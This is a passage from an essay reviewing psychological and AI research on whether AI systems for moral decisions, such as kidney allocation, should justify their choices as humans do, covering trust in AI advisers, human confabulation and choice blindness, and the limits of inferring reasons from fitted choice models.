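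The study is good evidence that people want an AI judge to justify its decisions about as much as they want a human judge to, though about two-thirds of the participants were under 35 and nearly 60% were liberal. Participants only rated how far they agreed with one sentence, that the agent should justify its advice or decision. Later authors have read more into the result. Keswani and colleagues cite the study as showing that people expect AI to justify its judgments and decision processes "to the same extent as humans", which is close to the result for decision-makers, although the sentence participants rated did not mention processes. Cousins and colleagues cite it for the different claim that people expect an AI to justify its moral decisions in a similar manner to humans. But participants did not say what a justification should contain, and they saw no examples, so a person who wanted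 a list of risk factors could have given the same rating as one who wanted a moral argument.

Lima and colleagues were the first to read too much into their results, when they concluded in the original paper that AI systems need to be interpretable. A program can be fully interpretable and still not justify its decisions, as the kidney sum shows. They do recommend further research into what types of explanation the public expects.

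### What kind of reasoning do people prefer?

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, came closer to asking about how an AI reasons. They described three imaginary kinds of AI to 150 people in the US. The first could not accurately explain how it reached its decisions. The second could, but its reasoning might feel foreign. The third could too, and its designers had made it reason as a thoughtful, informed person would. Participants were to assume that all three were equally accurate. A statistically significant majority preferred the third AI for five of 16 tasks, including medical allocation, bail and advice about a moral dilemma. Participants leaned towards the second for flagging credit card fraud and the first for predicting the weather.

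Participants then answered more detailed questions about kidney allocation and self-driving cars. Most called accuracy essential. More than a quarter considered it essential that an AI decide as they would with enough time and information, and another quarter considered this very desirable. When they ranked possible systems, they preferred a human-like AI that they could not modify to a machine-like one that they could modify. Both systems were easy to understand, so participants apparently wanted human-like reasoning for other reasons too.

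The survey's wording makes this result less impressive. It compared the human-like AI to a thoughtful, informed person but didn't describe the others as favorably. In the ranking question, it described the machine-like AI as reasoning very differently from how the participant would want to reason. Participants may therefore have been choosing good reasoning over bad. Higher stakes also increased the influence of other factors on trust more than that of similar reasoning. On a scale from 0 to 5, the influence of similar reasoning was 0.37 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones. The increase was 0.80 for a clear explanation and 0.76 for correcting the participant's own biases, which an AI can't do if it reasons exactly as the participant does.

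The meaning of "equally accurate" is also unclear for a kidney decision, which has no ground truth. In the ranking question about cars, the researchers defined accuracy as matching the decisions the participant would make with enough time and information. This definition makes sense for someone delegating her own decisions, but patient A, who did not get the kidney, did not delegate the decision to anyone.

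An experiment by Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated agreement with a decision from agreement with the reasons for it. The team measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed them three AI advisers' answers to eight everyday dilemmas. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare a work presentation. For a participant who put caring for others above achievement, the advisers were as follows:

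- One recommended the party because being there shows care for the friend. It matched both the decision that the participant's values favoured and the reasons.
- One recommended the party because turning up is good for the participant's reputation. It matched only the decision.
- One recommended staying at home because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself. It matched only the reasons.

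Participants said they would ask the third kind of adviser 40% of the time, compared with 31% for the first and 29% for the second. This is weak evidence that people care more about reasons than decisions, because matching reasons made no detectable difference when two advisers recommended the same option. The team had also inferred each participant's favoured decision from the questionnaire, without using their own choice. Someone who values friendship may still want to stay at home, and the third adviser gave a caring reason for doing so.

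The preference weakened when participants chose advisers for new tasks, such as screening job candidates or dividing a donation between charities. No adviser was clearly ahead, and many people refused all three. The refusal rate was 12% when the AI would only be consulted and 38% when it would act for them in the same tasks. This fits the kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues, in which 13 of 20 people thought AI could be useful and 17 urged caution. A surgeon might welcome an AI that uses her own values to argue for the other patient, but not let it make the decision.

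### Trust from reasons and trust from results

People may trust an AI because they agree with its reasoning or because it has a record of good results. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) explain how these differ in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They say a person trusts an AI when she believes it will keep to some contract, meaning a particular expectation about its behaviour, and accepts the risk that it won't. The contract has to be explicit because a surgeon may trust a model to forecast survival but not to rank patients.

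They call trust intrinsic when it comes from the AI's reasoning. The person must understand how the AI really reaches its decisions, and that process must match her own idea of how such decisions should be made. A can easily understand the kidney sum, but it will give her no intrinsic trust if she thinks dependents should not count. A rationalisation would not give her intrinsic trust either, because even if she agreed with it, she would not understand the real process.

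Extrinsic trust comes from the AI's behaviour, as when patients trust a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses. Jacovi and colleagues list three sources for it: expert opinion, results from actual use, and test sets with known correct answers. Each can work for a survival forecast, but none works well for deciding who should come first, because test sets and results from use both need a record of right answers, and experts disagree about allocation too.

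A hospital can build a record for narrower contracts, for example by showing that the model gives the same score to patients who differ only in race. Even then, people have to agree on what the contract requires, and Jacovi and colleagues point out that no single measure of fairness captures everything people mean by it.

Their account also distinguishes warranted from unwarranted trust. Trust is warranted if the AI's ability to keep the contract causes it. Researchers can test this by making the AI better or worse and seeing whether people's trust changes. If surgeons trusted a kidney model just as much after someone had secretly replaced its weights with random numbers, their trust would be unwarranted. It might have come from a polished screen design. In one case that Jacovi and colleagues cite, such a design raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy.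 Tone can have a similar effect. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, participants tended to find a warm chatbot more trustworthy when little was at stake. In serious situations, they saw more moral agency in one that sounded competent.

### Distrust of machines and distrust of people

Psychologists have long known that people can distrust a machine even when it performs as well as a human. In 2018, Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* extended this finding to morality. The aversion seemed to come from a belief that machines lack inner experience. Lima and colleagues suggest that people may partly have been reacting to unexplained decisions, because earlier research had not controlled for whether the machine could explain its decisions.

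Later experiments make it less likely that this explains all of the aversion. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 people in the UK. In the first, 1,008 participants read dilemmas such as whether to redirect poisonous gas from a room with several people into a room with one. An adviser recommended either sacrificing the one person for the greater good or refusing because killing is wrong. Half the participants believed the adviser was human and half believed it was an AI, but the supposed human and AI advisers gave the same advice with the same one-sentence reason. Participants still trusted the AI less, were less willing to rely on it again, and placed more blame on anyone who followed its advice.

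The effect on trust was modest, with a standardised size of 0.12 in the first study and 0.29 in the second, which had 1,030 participants. Whether people agreed with the advice predicted their trust much better. They also tended to distrust advisers of either kind who recommended killing one person as a means of saving others, even after the researchers accounted for agreement.

The more participants agreed with a human adviser, the more they expected to agree with that adviser about a different problem. Agreeing with an AI did not raise their expectations in the same way, and Myers and Everett suggest that people see good advice from an AI as a fluke. If so, an AI would struggle to earn extrinsic trust in moral matters through its track record, even if everyone could recognise a right answer.

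The last study, with 377 people, compared advisers who answered three versions of a dilemma about killing a colleague to stop a bomb. Participants most trusted the adviser who always refused. They had less trust in one who refused to kill one person to save five but agreed when the number rose to 1,000, even though many people would think that change morally relevant. When participants guessed which adviser was most likely to be an AI, 48.5% picked the one who always recommended the killing. People might also distrust a kidney formula that adds up life-years, although choosing between two patients is very different from killing a colleague.

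People can favour AI because they distrust other people. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, studied AI systems that uphold moral rules others have already set, such as a ban on forced labour in a company's supply chain. Across five studies, participants rated AI more favourably than humans in this role because they thought it had no ulterior motives. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) makes a related connection in its title. Its participants chose a guide for each of 30 factual, emotional and moral situations from options that included a chatbot, a peer and a priest.

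People might want an impartial machine to replace a decision-maker like the surgeon who liked some of his patients more than others. But Nyilasy and colleagues' result applies most clearly to a machine that follows agreed rules. The public might accept software that applies a published kidney formula without exceptions, and still object to software that sets the formula's weights. A preference model falls between the two because it applies its weights impartially, but those weights are estimates of what respondents would choose, and nobody may have agreed to them as a rule.

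### Do explanations earn trust or just get it?

People's stated trust in an AI is a poor guide to whether its advice will influence them. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), participants read advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five. The researchers varied whether the advice came with an argument and whether participants thought it came from ChatGPT or from an unnamed moral adviser. The advice shifted people's judgments with or without an argument. Myers and Everett describe an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT's advice had the same influence whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or to a human. People may therefore follow an adviser they claim to distrust, even if it gives them no reason to.

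Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) found in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that people deferred more selectively, deciding one response at a time. Neither the AI's past performance nor good reasons alone explained when they deferred. This fits poorly with both routes to trust that Jacovi and colleagues describe, one based on a track record and the other on the quality of the reasoning.

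Explanations can also lead people to accept an AI's mistakes. Park and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. They also cite research in which people looked less closely at an AI's reasoning once they agreed with its conclusion. A surgeon who already prefers patient B may barely read the model's reasons for choosing B. The reasons would help her most when the model disagrees with her, but only if she understands them, which is far from certain. Keswani and colleagues (2026) review evidence that even experts often misunderstand AI explanations, and that researchers have tested fewer than 1% of explanation methods for whether people understand them.

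The same review includes studies of doctors and of triage, which is closer to kidney allocation than gas-filled rooms are. Dermatologists trusted a melanoma-detecting AI more when its explanations overlapped with their own. Military triage experts and members of the public were more willing to delegate to an AI if they thought it made medical decisions as they would. In dermatology, overlap can be a useful sign, because a laboratory can check whether the mole was cancerous. In triage or kidney allocation, a doctor who trusts a model because it shares her priorities may be warranted in trusting it to decide as she would, but that gives A no assurance that the priorities are fair.

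For the same reason, an explanation can succeed even if it lowers trust. Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as successful when it makes people distrust an AI that deserves distrust. If childless patients lost confidence in the model after a hospital published its weight of 0.50 per dependent, they might have understood the weight perfectly. To find out whether their distrust was warranted, a researcher would first have to decide which rankings were fairer, then make the model's rankings more or less fair and see whether trust rose or fell accordingly.

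## How well do people explain their own moral choices?

Many people want an AI to reason about moral decisions as they would. The simplest way to learn how people reason is to ask them, as Keswani and colleagues did in interviews about kidney allocation.

### What people say when they choose between patients

The team interviewed 20 people online between January and July 2024. It recruited them through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and paid each at least $20. All lived in the US, 13 were women, and on average they were socially liberal. They did not need experience of kidney disease. The interviewer explained what dialysis is like and asked each participant to imagine joining a hospital committee that was writing new rules for allocating kidneys.

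After discussing which features should count, participants made three choices, each between two patients, while thinking aloud. The team tailored the first choice to the features each participant considered relevant. The other two were the same for everybody and came from an earlier study in which many people had answered them differently on different occasions. In one, the first patient would gain five more years of life than the second and had one more dependent, but the second had waited two years longer. Fourteen of the 20 participants chose the first patient. In the other, a patient with a dependent would gain ten years and a patient without one would gain twenty. Twelve chose the patient with the dependent.

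Participants seldom weighed all six features. Most relied on heuristics, simple decision rules that ignore some of the information. The table shows four of their rules applied to patients A and B, introduced earlier. A would gain 15 years, has no dependents and has waited two years. B would gain 10 years, has two dependents and has waited four years.

| Rule | How a participant used it | Effect on A and B |
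|---|---|---|
| Treat dependents as none or any | Losing a parent is terrible whether it happens to one child or two | B's two dependents count the same as one |
| Ignore small differences | A two-year gap in waiting was too small to matter | B's longer wait drops out |
| Let one feature decide | Life-years come first, and dependents matter only if life-years are close | A gets the kidney, unless five years counts as close |
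| Count points | Each patient gets a point for every advantage | B gets the kidney, by two points to one |

People also combined rules. One participant gave three points to one patient and two to the other, then added that dependents and life-years should count for more. Another ranked waiting time highly but would overrule it for someone with only a year to live. Two thought dependents mattered only if they were young, or if the patient was young enough to have young children.

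Participants who agreed that a feature mattered often disagreed about why. Some valued years on the waiting list as a sign of urgency, some as a measure of how long the patient had suffered, and some because they thought it fair to serve a queue in order. Several counted waiting time only once it reached about five years. They took this threshold from the interviewer, who had told them that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average, so their rule was partly a product of the interview.

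The interviewer then showed participants five descriptions of how people decide and asked how well each fitted them. Three were about feelings: following one's gut, avoiding regret and seeking satisfaction. The other two were following a series of if-then rules and giving each feature a weight. Most participants said that weights fitted them best, but when the interviewer asked for the weights, they could only say which features counted for more. Half of the 20 had also used cut-offs or other rules that a plain weighted sum can't reproduce, so at least some of those who chose weights had not simply added them up. Many confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide, which is understandable, since the interviewer had asked them to do both at once. Keswani and colleagues learned more from the reasons people gave for particular choices than from these general descriptions.

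Four participants changed their opinions while they talked. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two changed their view of whether dependents should count. Another had said that working hours shouldn't matter, but then used them as a clue to the patient's quality of life. Six participants expressed uncertainty. Some of them wanted more information about the patients, which they said might change their answer.

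Their hopes and fears about AI also reflected how they saw their own reasoning. Three participants worried about their own biases, such as valuing dependents because they were parents themselves, and imagined that an AI could be more objective. One liked the idea of letting a computer do the "cold math" to avoid feeling guilty. Others feared errors, bias against marginalised groups or a lack of empathy, and several wanted a human to make the final decision. One participant, P8, objected that AIs "don't think like a human" and "don't have my thought process". But P8's thought process was still taking shape, so an AI could hardly have copied it. P8 was one of the four participants who changed their opinions, and one of two whose strategy the researchers couldn't describe consistently from one choice to the next.

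Twenty people making three choices each can show what kinds of rules people describe, but not how common the rules are. Keswani and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not tell whether participants left out considerations that had influenced them. Psychologists have studied that problem in experiments by controlling the cause of a choice and then asking people to explain the choice.

### Causes that people fail to report

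*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes several such experiments. In one, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was the best quality. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position had affected their choice, nearly everyone said no.

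In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named products. Those who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students giving the expected answer doubled from 10% to 20%. They explained their answers by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known brand or that they liked the box. About half of these students would presumably have given the same answer without the cue, so some of the explanations may have been right. When the researchers asked about the cues directly, about a third of the students said the cues had probably had an effect. But for some cues nobody reported an influence, and for others the number of students who reported one was more than twice the number the cue could have influenced.

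A third experiment is closer to the case of the surgeon who liked some patients more than others. Students watched an interview with a teacher who was either warm or cold. Those who saw the cold version disliked him and rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent as irritating, though these were essentially the same in both versions. They denied that disliking him had affected those ratings and claimed instead that these traits had made them dislike him, which reversed cause and effect.

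Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain their choices by working out what would plausibly make someone choose that way, much as an outsider would, rather than by observing the cause. In one supporting experiment, students read a passage from a novel with or without certain descriptions. The descriptions made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact. Most students who read them believed they had increased the impact, and students who first read the passage without them guessed that they would have had nearly the same effect.

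Nisbett and Wilson raised some objections to their own work. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. A cue could also have contributed to a choice without being its main cause, in which case a student who named something else was not mistaken. In one experiment, most people who had watched a film out of focus correctly said that this had not affected their ratings.

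Their theory predicts that people will report what influenced them accurately when the influence is noticeable and seems a likely cause. A kidney comparison lists each patient's features, so a participant who says they chose based on life-years may well be right. Participants would be much less likely to notice that they were influenced by which patient appeared on the left, or by a description that reminded them of a relative. A surgeon who has met her patients is exposed to many more influences of this kind than someone reading six lines of data.

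### Do people hold moral judgements without reasons?

The best-known evidence about moral reasons comes from *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000). The researchers told 31 University of Virginia students a story about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, in private, using two forms of contraception. The siblings enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer asked each student whether this was wrong and challenged every reason they gave. For instance, if a student mentioned birth defects, the interviewer would point out that the siblings had used contraception.

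Only 20% of the students approved at first, and only 32% after the challenges. Many of the others dropped one reason after another and finally said they knew it was wrong but couldn't explain why. Haidt and his co-authors called this moral dumbfounding, in which a person is puzzled but stubbornly keeps a judgement without reasons to support it. Haidt argued that a flash of revulsion had produced the judgement and that the students searched for reasons afterwards. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) write in *Our multi-system moral psychology* that findings of this kind were a central motivation for the theory that moral judgements are rapid, automatic and unconscious.

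Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, doubted that the students had lacked reasons and suspected that people did not believe the story. When 24 students rated its claims from 0 to 100, the average was 83 for the claim that the siblings would keep the secret, but only 25 for the claim that their relationship would not suffer and 20 for the claim that nobody would be worse off.

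Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 more students, of whom 21 disapproved of the siblings' act. Nineteen of these heard an argument that no harm had occurred or would occur, and none changed their verdict. Fifteen of the 21 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but felt the act was wrong, so they looked dumbfounded. But all 21 said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. The researchers pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, and all agreed they had been wrong to abandon their earlier reasons. Most said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to assume the act was harmless.

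In a final study of 53 students, Royzman and colleagues counted people as lacking reasons only if they believed both that the story was harmless and that harmless acts can't be wrong. Fourteen did, and four of them had condemned the siblings. After interviews about the inconsistency, only one still fitted the definition of dumbfounding.

In *Reasons or Rationalisations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues replied that people may endorse a reason that played no part in their judgement. Suppose someone turns down a swim because it's too much effort, and a friend adds that the beach will be crowded. The first person may agree, but the crowd did not cause the decision. McHugh and colleagues also pointed out that Royzman's interviews had pressured people to look consistent.

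McHugh and colleagues gave the story to 110 people, 20 of whom said that it was wrong but that they couldn't think of a reason. Royzman's test left 14 people who had endorsed neither kind of reason, and none of them was dumbfounded. When McHugh and colleagues instead excluded only people who had both volunteered a reason and endorsed it, 52 remained, of whom eight were dumbfounded. They also found a problem with relying on endorsement. Of the 22 people who saw nothing wrong with the siblings' behaviour, 12 had endorsed a reason for condemning it, which can't have been guiding their judgement.

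Neither test can identify the cause of a judgement. Endorsement may count reasons that people didn't use, while McHugh's test misses reasons that people had but didn't write down. In McHugh's sample, 18% of people were dumbfounded before any exclusions. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017) reports that 17% of people admitted to having no reasons in earlier interviews by the same team, which used four different stories. Dumbfounding probably happens, but much less often than one might infer from the 68% of the original students who never came to approve.

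It may also be uncommon in decisions about kidneys. Haidt and his colleagues wrote their story to remove the usual reasons for disapproval, whereas there are obvious reasons to choose either A or B. A surgeon who chooses on a hunch can still cite the life-years for A or the dependents for B, so an observer would find it hard to tell whether the stated reason led to the choice or was found afterwards.

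### Arguing for a choice one did not make

Swedish researchers tested this by asking people to explain choices they had not made. In their first experiment, participants repeatedly picked the more attractive of two faces and explained their choice. In three of the 15 trials, the researchers used a card trick to hand them the face they had not picked. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that participants failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time. Some then justified their choice by describing features that only the wrong face had. The researchers called this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness". *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) presented the work as a response to an odd gap, since no experimental programme had continued Nisbett and Wilson's famous article.

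Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, applied the trick to moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half saw general principles, and half saw issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the state should monitor email to fight crime. The statements were on a clipboard, and some were printed on a slip of paper stuck over the page. When participants turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the board and exposed statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had strongly agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted.

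The researchers asked participants to read three of their answers aloud and explain them, but two of the three had been reversed. Participants accepted slightly more than half of the reversals, and 69% accepted at least one. The accepted changes were large, averaging 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Participants noticed reversals more often when they had given extreme ratings, but they still missed almost a third of the reversed answers at the very ends of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the reversals than others.

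Three raters then read transcripts of the explanations without knowing which answers had been reversed. They judged that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. The raters' estimates of each speaker's position matched the reversed ratings that participants had accepted (a correlation of 0.71) about as well as they matched the untouched ones (0.59). A listener would therefore have had little chance of telling whether an explanation supported the speaker's real answer.

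The researchers tried to make it easy for participants to correct the false answers, in case some noticed but were too polite to complain. Afterwards they asked increasingly direct questions about whether anything had seemed odd, and counted anyone who then claimed to have felt suspicious as having noticed. The influence of the procedure itself is harder to rule out, because the interviewer restated each false answer before asking for an explanation. Participants may also have had reasons on both sides of a difficult issue and reported the ones that fitted the answer on the page. Hall and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and suggest that some of what they saw was openness to changing one's mind.

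The results also pose a problem for Haidt's account. Hall and colleagues argue that if strong gut feelings had produced people's opinions, the reversed statements should have felt wrong to them. Many participants apparently had no such feeling, and their new position may have come from the argument they were making.

This evidence shows that people can fluently explain a choice they didn't make, so fluency is poor evidence that an explanation is faithful. For example, if a surgeon chose patient B but a clerk mixed up the files and she had to explain why she had chosen patient A, she might make a good case for A. The evidence doesn't prove that people's explanations of their real choices are false.

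### What people can state, and why they give reasons anyway

People are more aware of some of their moral principles than of others. Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser tested this in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (2006). They gave people pairs of dilemmas that differed in only one respect and asked those who judged the two cases differently to explain why. Participants tended to judge harm as worse when someone caused it by acting rather than by failing to act, when it involved physical contact, and when it was a means to a goal rather than a side effect. They could generally state the first two of these principles, but usually not the third.

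This result lies between the extremes. People should have succeeded on all three principles if they knew their reasons by introspection, and failed on all three if they invented them, unless guesses about human behaviour happen to pick out two of the principles. The experiment also suggests a way to study choices about kidney allocation. Researchers can vary one feature at a time, see which changes affect a person's choices, and then check whether that person's stated reasons mention those features.

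Cushman later argued, in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020), that inventing a reason after the fact can be useful. Much of what people do comes from habit, instinct or social norms, which may contain good information that nobody has put into words. A person can extract some of that information, and reason with it later, by asking what beliefs and aims would make sense of an action. Suppose a surgeon habitually favours patients the nurses know well. When asked why, she says these patients take their medicines reliably. This may not be what caused her choices, but if it's true, she has learned something from her habit and can now look for reliable patients the nurses have never met.

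The argument depends on the habit being worth learning from. If the surgeon favours patients who share her background, the same process will lead her to a respectable belief that supports a prejudice, namely that those patients take their medicines more reliably. She would have to check whether this is true, but the rationalisation at least gives her a claim she can check.

In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could persuade others and evaluate their arguments. Their theory predicts that people will be lazy and one-sided when defending their own views, but more demanding when they hear someone else's arguments.

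Mercier tested this with Emmanuel Trouche and two of the choice blindness researchers in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). Participants solved logic problems and gave arguments for their answers. The researchers later showed them one of their own arguments as if it came from somebody else. Of the participants who didn't notice it was their own, more than half rejected the argument, and they were more likely to reject bad arguments than good ones. The problems had correct answers, unlike a choice between two patients, so people may not judge moral arguments as well. But the finding suggests that a surgeon's reasons will be better if she has to give them to someone who disagrees.

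### Three meanings of justifying a decision "as humans do"

Asking an AI to justify its decisions as humans do could mean asking it to report what actually caused them. People do this unreliably. They may name the right feature when given a short list, but they miss influences that seem implausible and sometimes reverse cause and effect. A simple formula for allocating kidneys is already a more reliable guide to the causes of its decisions, because anyone can inspect it.

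The demand could instead mean that an AI should give reasons that others can assess. People easily give such reasons, even for opinions they never held. Patient A can dispute the claim that B's children need a parent, whatever made the surgeon choose B. But because people can find reasons for choosing either patient, a good argument for B does not show that the hospital used it or would have decided differently without it.

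It could also mean that an AI should answer follow-up questions and revise its decision when an objection succeeds. Keswani and colleagues favour something like this. They note that people usually justify decisions to one another through an "iterative exchange", while most research on interpretable AI aims at fixed descriptions of a model. Some of their participants changed their minds about dependents just because the interviewer asked for their reasons. People are much less willing to change their minds about taboos. None of the 19 students whom Royzman's team challenged changed their verdict on the siblings, and only eight of McHugh's 110 participants changed theirs. Willingness to discuss a decision is also not enough. A surgeon who admits that A is right about childless patients but ranks the next one just as low has not revised anything.

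## Can a model fitted to choices show the reasons behind them?

People who reason differently can make the same choices, so researchers may not be able to work out people's reasons from their choices alone. Asking people directly is also unreliable, because they often misreport their reasons.

A person might care whether a patient has dependents but not how many. She could give 1.0 to any patient with at least one dependent, and add the invented weights of 0.10 per life-year gained and 0.15 per year waited. The weighted sum from earlier differs only in giving 0.50 for each dependent. Patient A has no dependents and scores 1.8 under both rules. Patient B has two dependents, which are worth 1.0 under both rules, and scores 2.6.

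Now take two new patients, C and D, who have waited equally long, so that waiting makes no difference.

| | Weighted sum | Person who counts any dependents as 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| C: 15 life-years, 1 dependent | 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0 | 1.5 + 1.0 = 2.5 |
| D: 10 life-years, 3 dependents | 1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0 |
| Chance of choosing D | 62% | 38% |

If a researcher had shown her only patients with no dependents or with two, both rules would have fitted her answers equally well, and the researcher could not have told them apart. If a hospital then used the weighted sum to apply her values to C and D, D would get the kidney because of a view about large families that she doesn't hold.

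Anyone who suspects that she is using the shortcut can ask her about C and D. Keswani and colleagues (2026) suggest questions of this kind, in which a researcher changes the features that a person called important and checks whether the person's choices change as their stated reasoning predicts. This works when two rules disagree about some pair of patients, but some rules agree about every pair.

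### Accurate predictions from the wrong rule

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, gave the example of a judge who rates people from two scores, X and Y. The formula $\sqrt{X^2+Y^2+2XY}$ predicts her ratings with 95% accuracy. For positive scores, this formula equals X + Y, so adding the scores predicts the ratings equally well. No further rating could show which calculation the judge did, if she did either. Hoffman concluded that even perfect prediction would not show that anyone had discovered the judge's mental process.

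Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate but have different crystal structures, so a chemist who knows only the formula can't tell them apart. Similarly, a model can predict someone's judgements correctly while the process that produces them remains unknown. Hoffman wanted models that predicted well and suggested further tests, and he did not require them to resemble anything in the judge's head. That is a sensible standard for a psychologist making forecasts, but it won't satisfy a patient who wants to know why a decision went against her.

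One of Hoffman's cases casts doubt on self-reports too. A psychologist rated people's sociability from eight personality scores and explained his method at length. He said he looked for patterns, paid most attention to extreme scores, and treated some scores as pairs that mattered only when both were very high or very low. Hoffman turned this description into a formula with curves and products. Its predictions had a correlation of .88 with the psychologist's ratings, but a plain weighted sum reached .91. Hoffman remarked that perhaps people like to think of themselves as more complex than they are. He also warned that this was a sample of one. The formula may have translated the psychologist's account badly, or a plain sum may be good at imitating complicated rules.

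Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gives strong support to the idea that weighted sums can imitate people's judgements well. He describes a study in which 80 graduate students predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from ten pieces of information, such as test scores and ratings by fellow students. Their predictions had an average correlation of .33 with the real grades. Weighted sums fitted to each student's predictions did better, averaging .50. But little of this success came from capturing how the students weighed the information, because sums with random weights, chosen only to count each piece of information in the right direction, averaged .51, and equal weights reached .60.

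Dawes explains that changing the weights barely changes the totals, as long as every feature keeps counting in the same direction. For example, the rules X + 2Y and 2X + Y have opposite priorities, but if X and Y are uncorrelated and have the same spread, the totals have a correlation of .80. If X and Y also follow bell curves, the two rules choose the same option in about 80% of random pairs. A model that reverses someone's priorities could therefore predict about four out of five of her choices. Researchers can make this mistake easier to spot by asking only about pairs in which each option is better on one feature, but even then the rules agree 59% of the time.

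The same issue has come up with language models. *Centaur* is a critique of a language model of the same name, which was trained on more than ten million choices from psychology experiments. It argues that "successful prediction does not imply successful explanation", and that the model behaves in wildly implausible ways when researchers make simple changes to an experiment. A weighted sum for allocating kidneys is at least small enough that people can work out what it would do in an unusual case.

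### What choices leave open

Choices also don't reveal whether people meant to choose as they did. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of what a person wants and a possibly faulty procedure that turns those wants into actions. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any wants, because one can always define a procedure that ignores the wants and produces the observed behaviour.

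Suppose a surgeon always chooses the patient with dependents. She may want to help families and know how to do it. She may want to harm families but always mistake the choice that helps them for the one that harms them. Or she may have no goal and simply follow a habit. All three explanations predict every choice she makes, so watching her for longer would not show which is correct.

Scientists often handle such problems by preferring the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here because some absurd accounts are simpler than the sensible one. An account in which the surgeon wants exactly what she does and never makes a mistake is very short, while a sensible account also has to describe her biases and lapses. Reversing both her wants and her competence in the sensible account adds almost nothing to its length. The argument depends on a reasonable measure of simplicity,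 which remains an open problem, but it does show that somebody has to assume something about which choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to David Hume's claim that facts alone can't establish what ought to be.

Nobody would seriously believe that a surgeon helps families by accident. People share many assumptions about how others think, and Armstrong and Mindermann suggest using those shared assumptions. But agreement is harder to reach in realistic cases. If a surgeon consistently favours patients from her home town, her choices don't show whether she believes in loyalty to neighbours or has a bias she would be ashamed to discover. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg hope to correct a model of a surgeon's choices for bias, and they would need to know which explanation is true to do so.

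When options differ in many ways, it can be hard to tell which difference led to a choice. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume the student liked Brown's small classes, not its earlier place in the alphabet. A standard Bradley-Terry model that represents both differences treats them as equally plausible causes. Kidney researchers avoid much of this problem by describing patients with only a few features.

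A short list of features still doesn't show why any of them matters. People in the kidney interviews cared about waiting time for different reasons, such as suffering or fairness, and each reason could produce the same weight of 0.15. Researchers could tell these reasons apart by asking about a patient who had waited six years without much suffering, but only if they had included suffering as a feature.

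### Editing, then comparing

If choices alone can't identify the process behind them, researchers have to add assumptions about how people decide. Cousins and colleagues (ICLR 2026) take theirs from psychology. They assume that a person first edits each feature and then compares the two options.

An editing function converts a feature's stated value into the amount that the person counts. For someone who treats all families alike, the function for dependents is 0 for no dependents and 1 for any number above that. Another person's function for life-years might flatten out, so that the twentieth extra year counts for less than the first. A function can also ignore a feature, or change with another feature, as when someone considers life-years only for patients without dependents. To compare two patients, a person might count the advantages of each, decide by the most important feature, or add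 up the edited values.

The version that adds them up has a compact formula. Write $x^{(i)}$ for feature $i$ of patient $x$, $h_i$ for the editing function of that feature, and $H(x_1,x_2)$ for the chance that the person chooses $x_1$ over $x_2$. Then

$$H(x_1,x_2)=\sigma\left(\sum_i h_i(x_1^{(i)})-\sum_i h_i(x_2^{(i)})\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns a difference in scores into a probability. If $\sigma$ is the Bradley-Terry curve and every editing function is a straight line, the formula becomes the familiar weighted sum, which statisticians call logistic regression when it is fitted to data. The new model can therefore represent everything logistic regression can, as well as editing functions with steps and bends.

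### Five axioms and what follows from them

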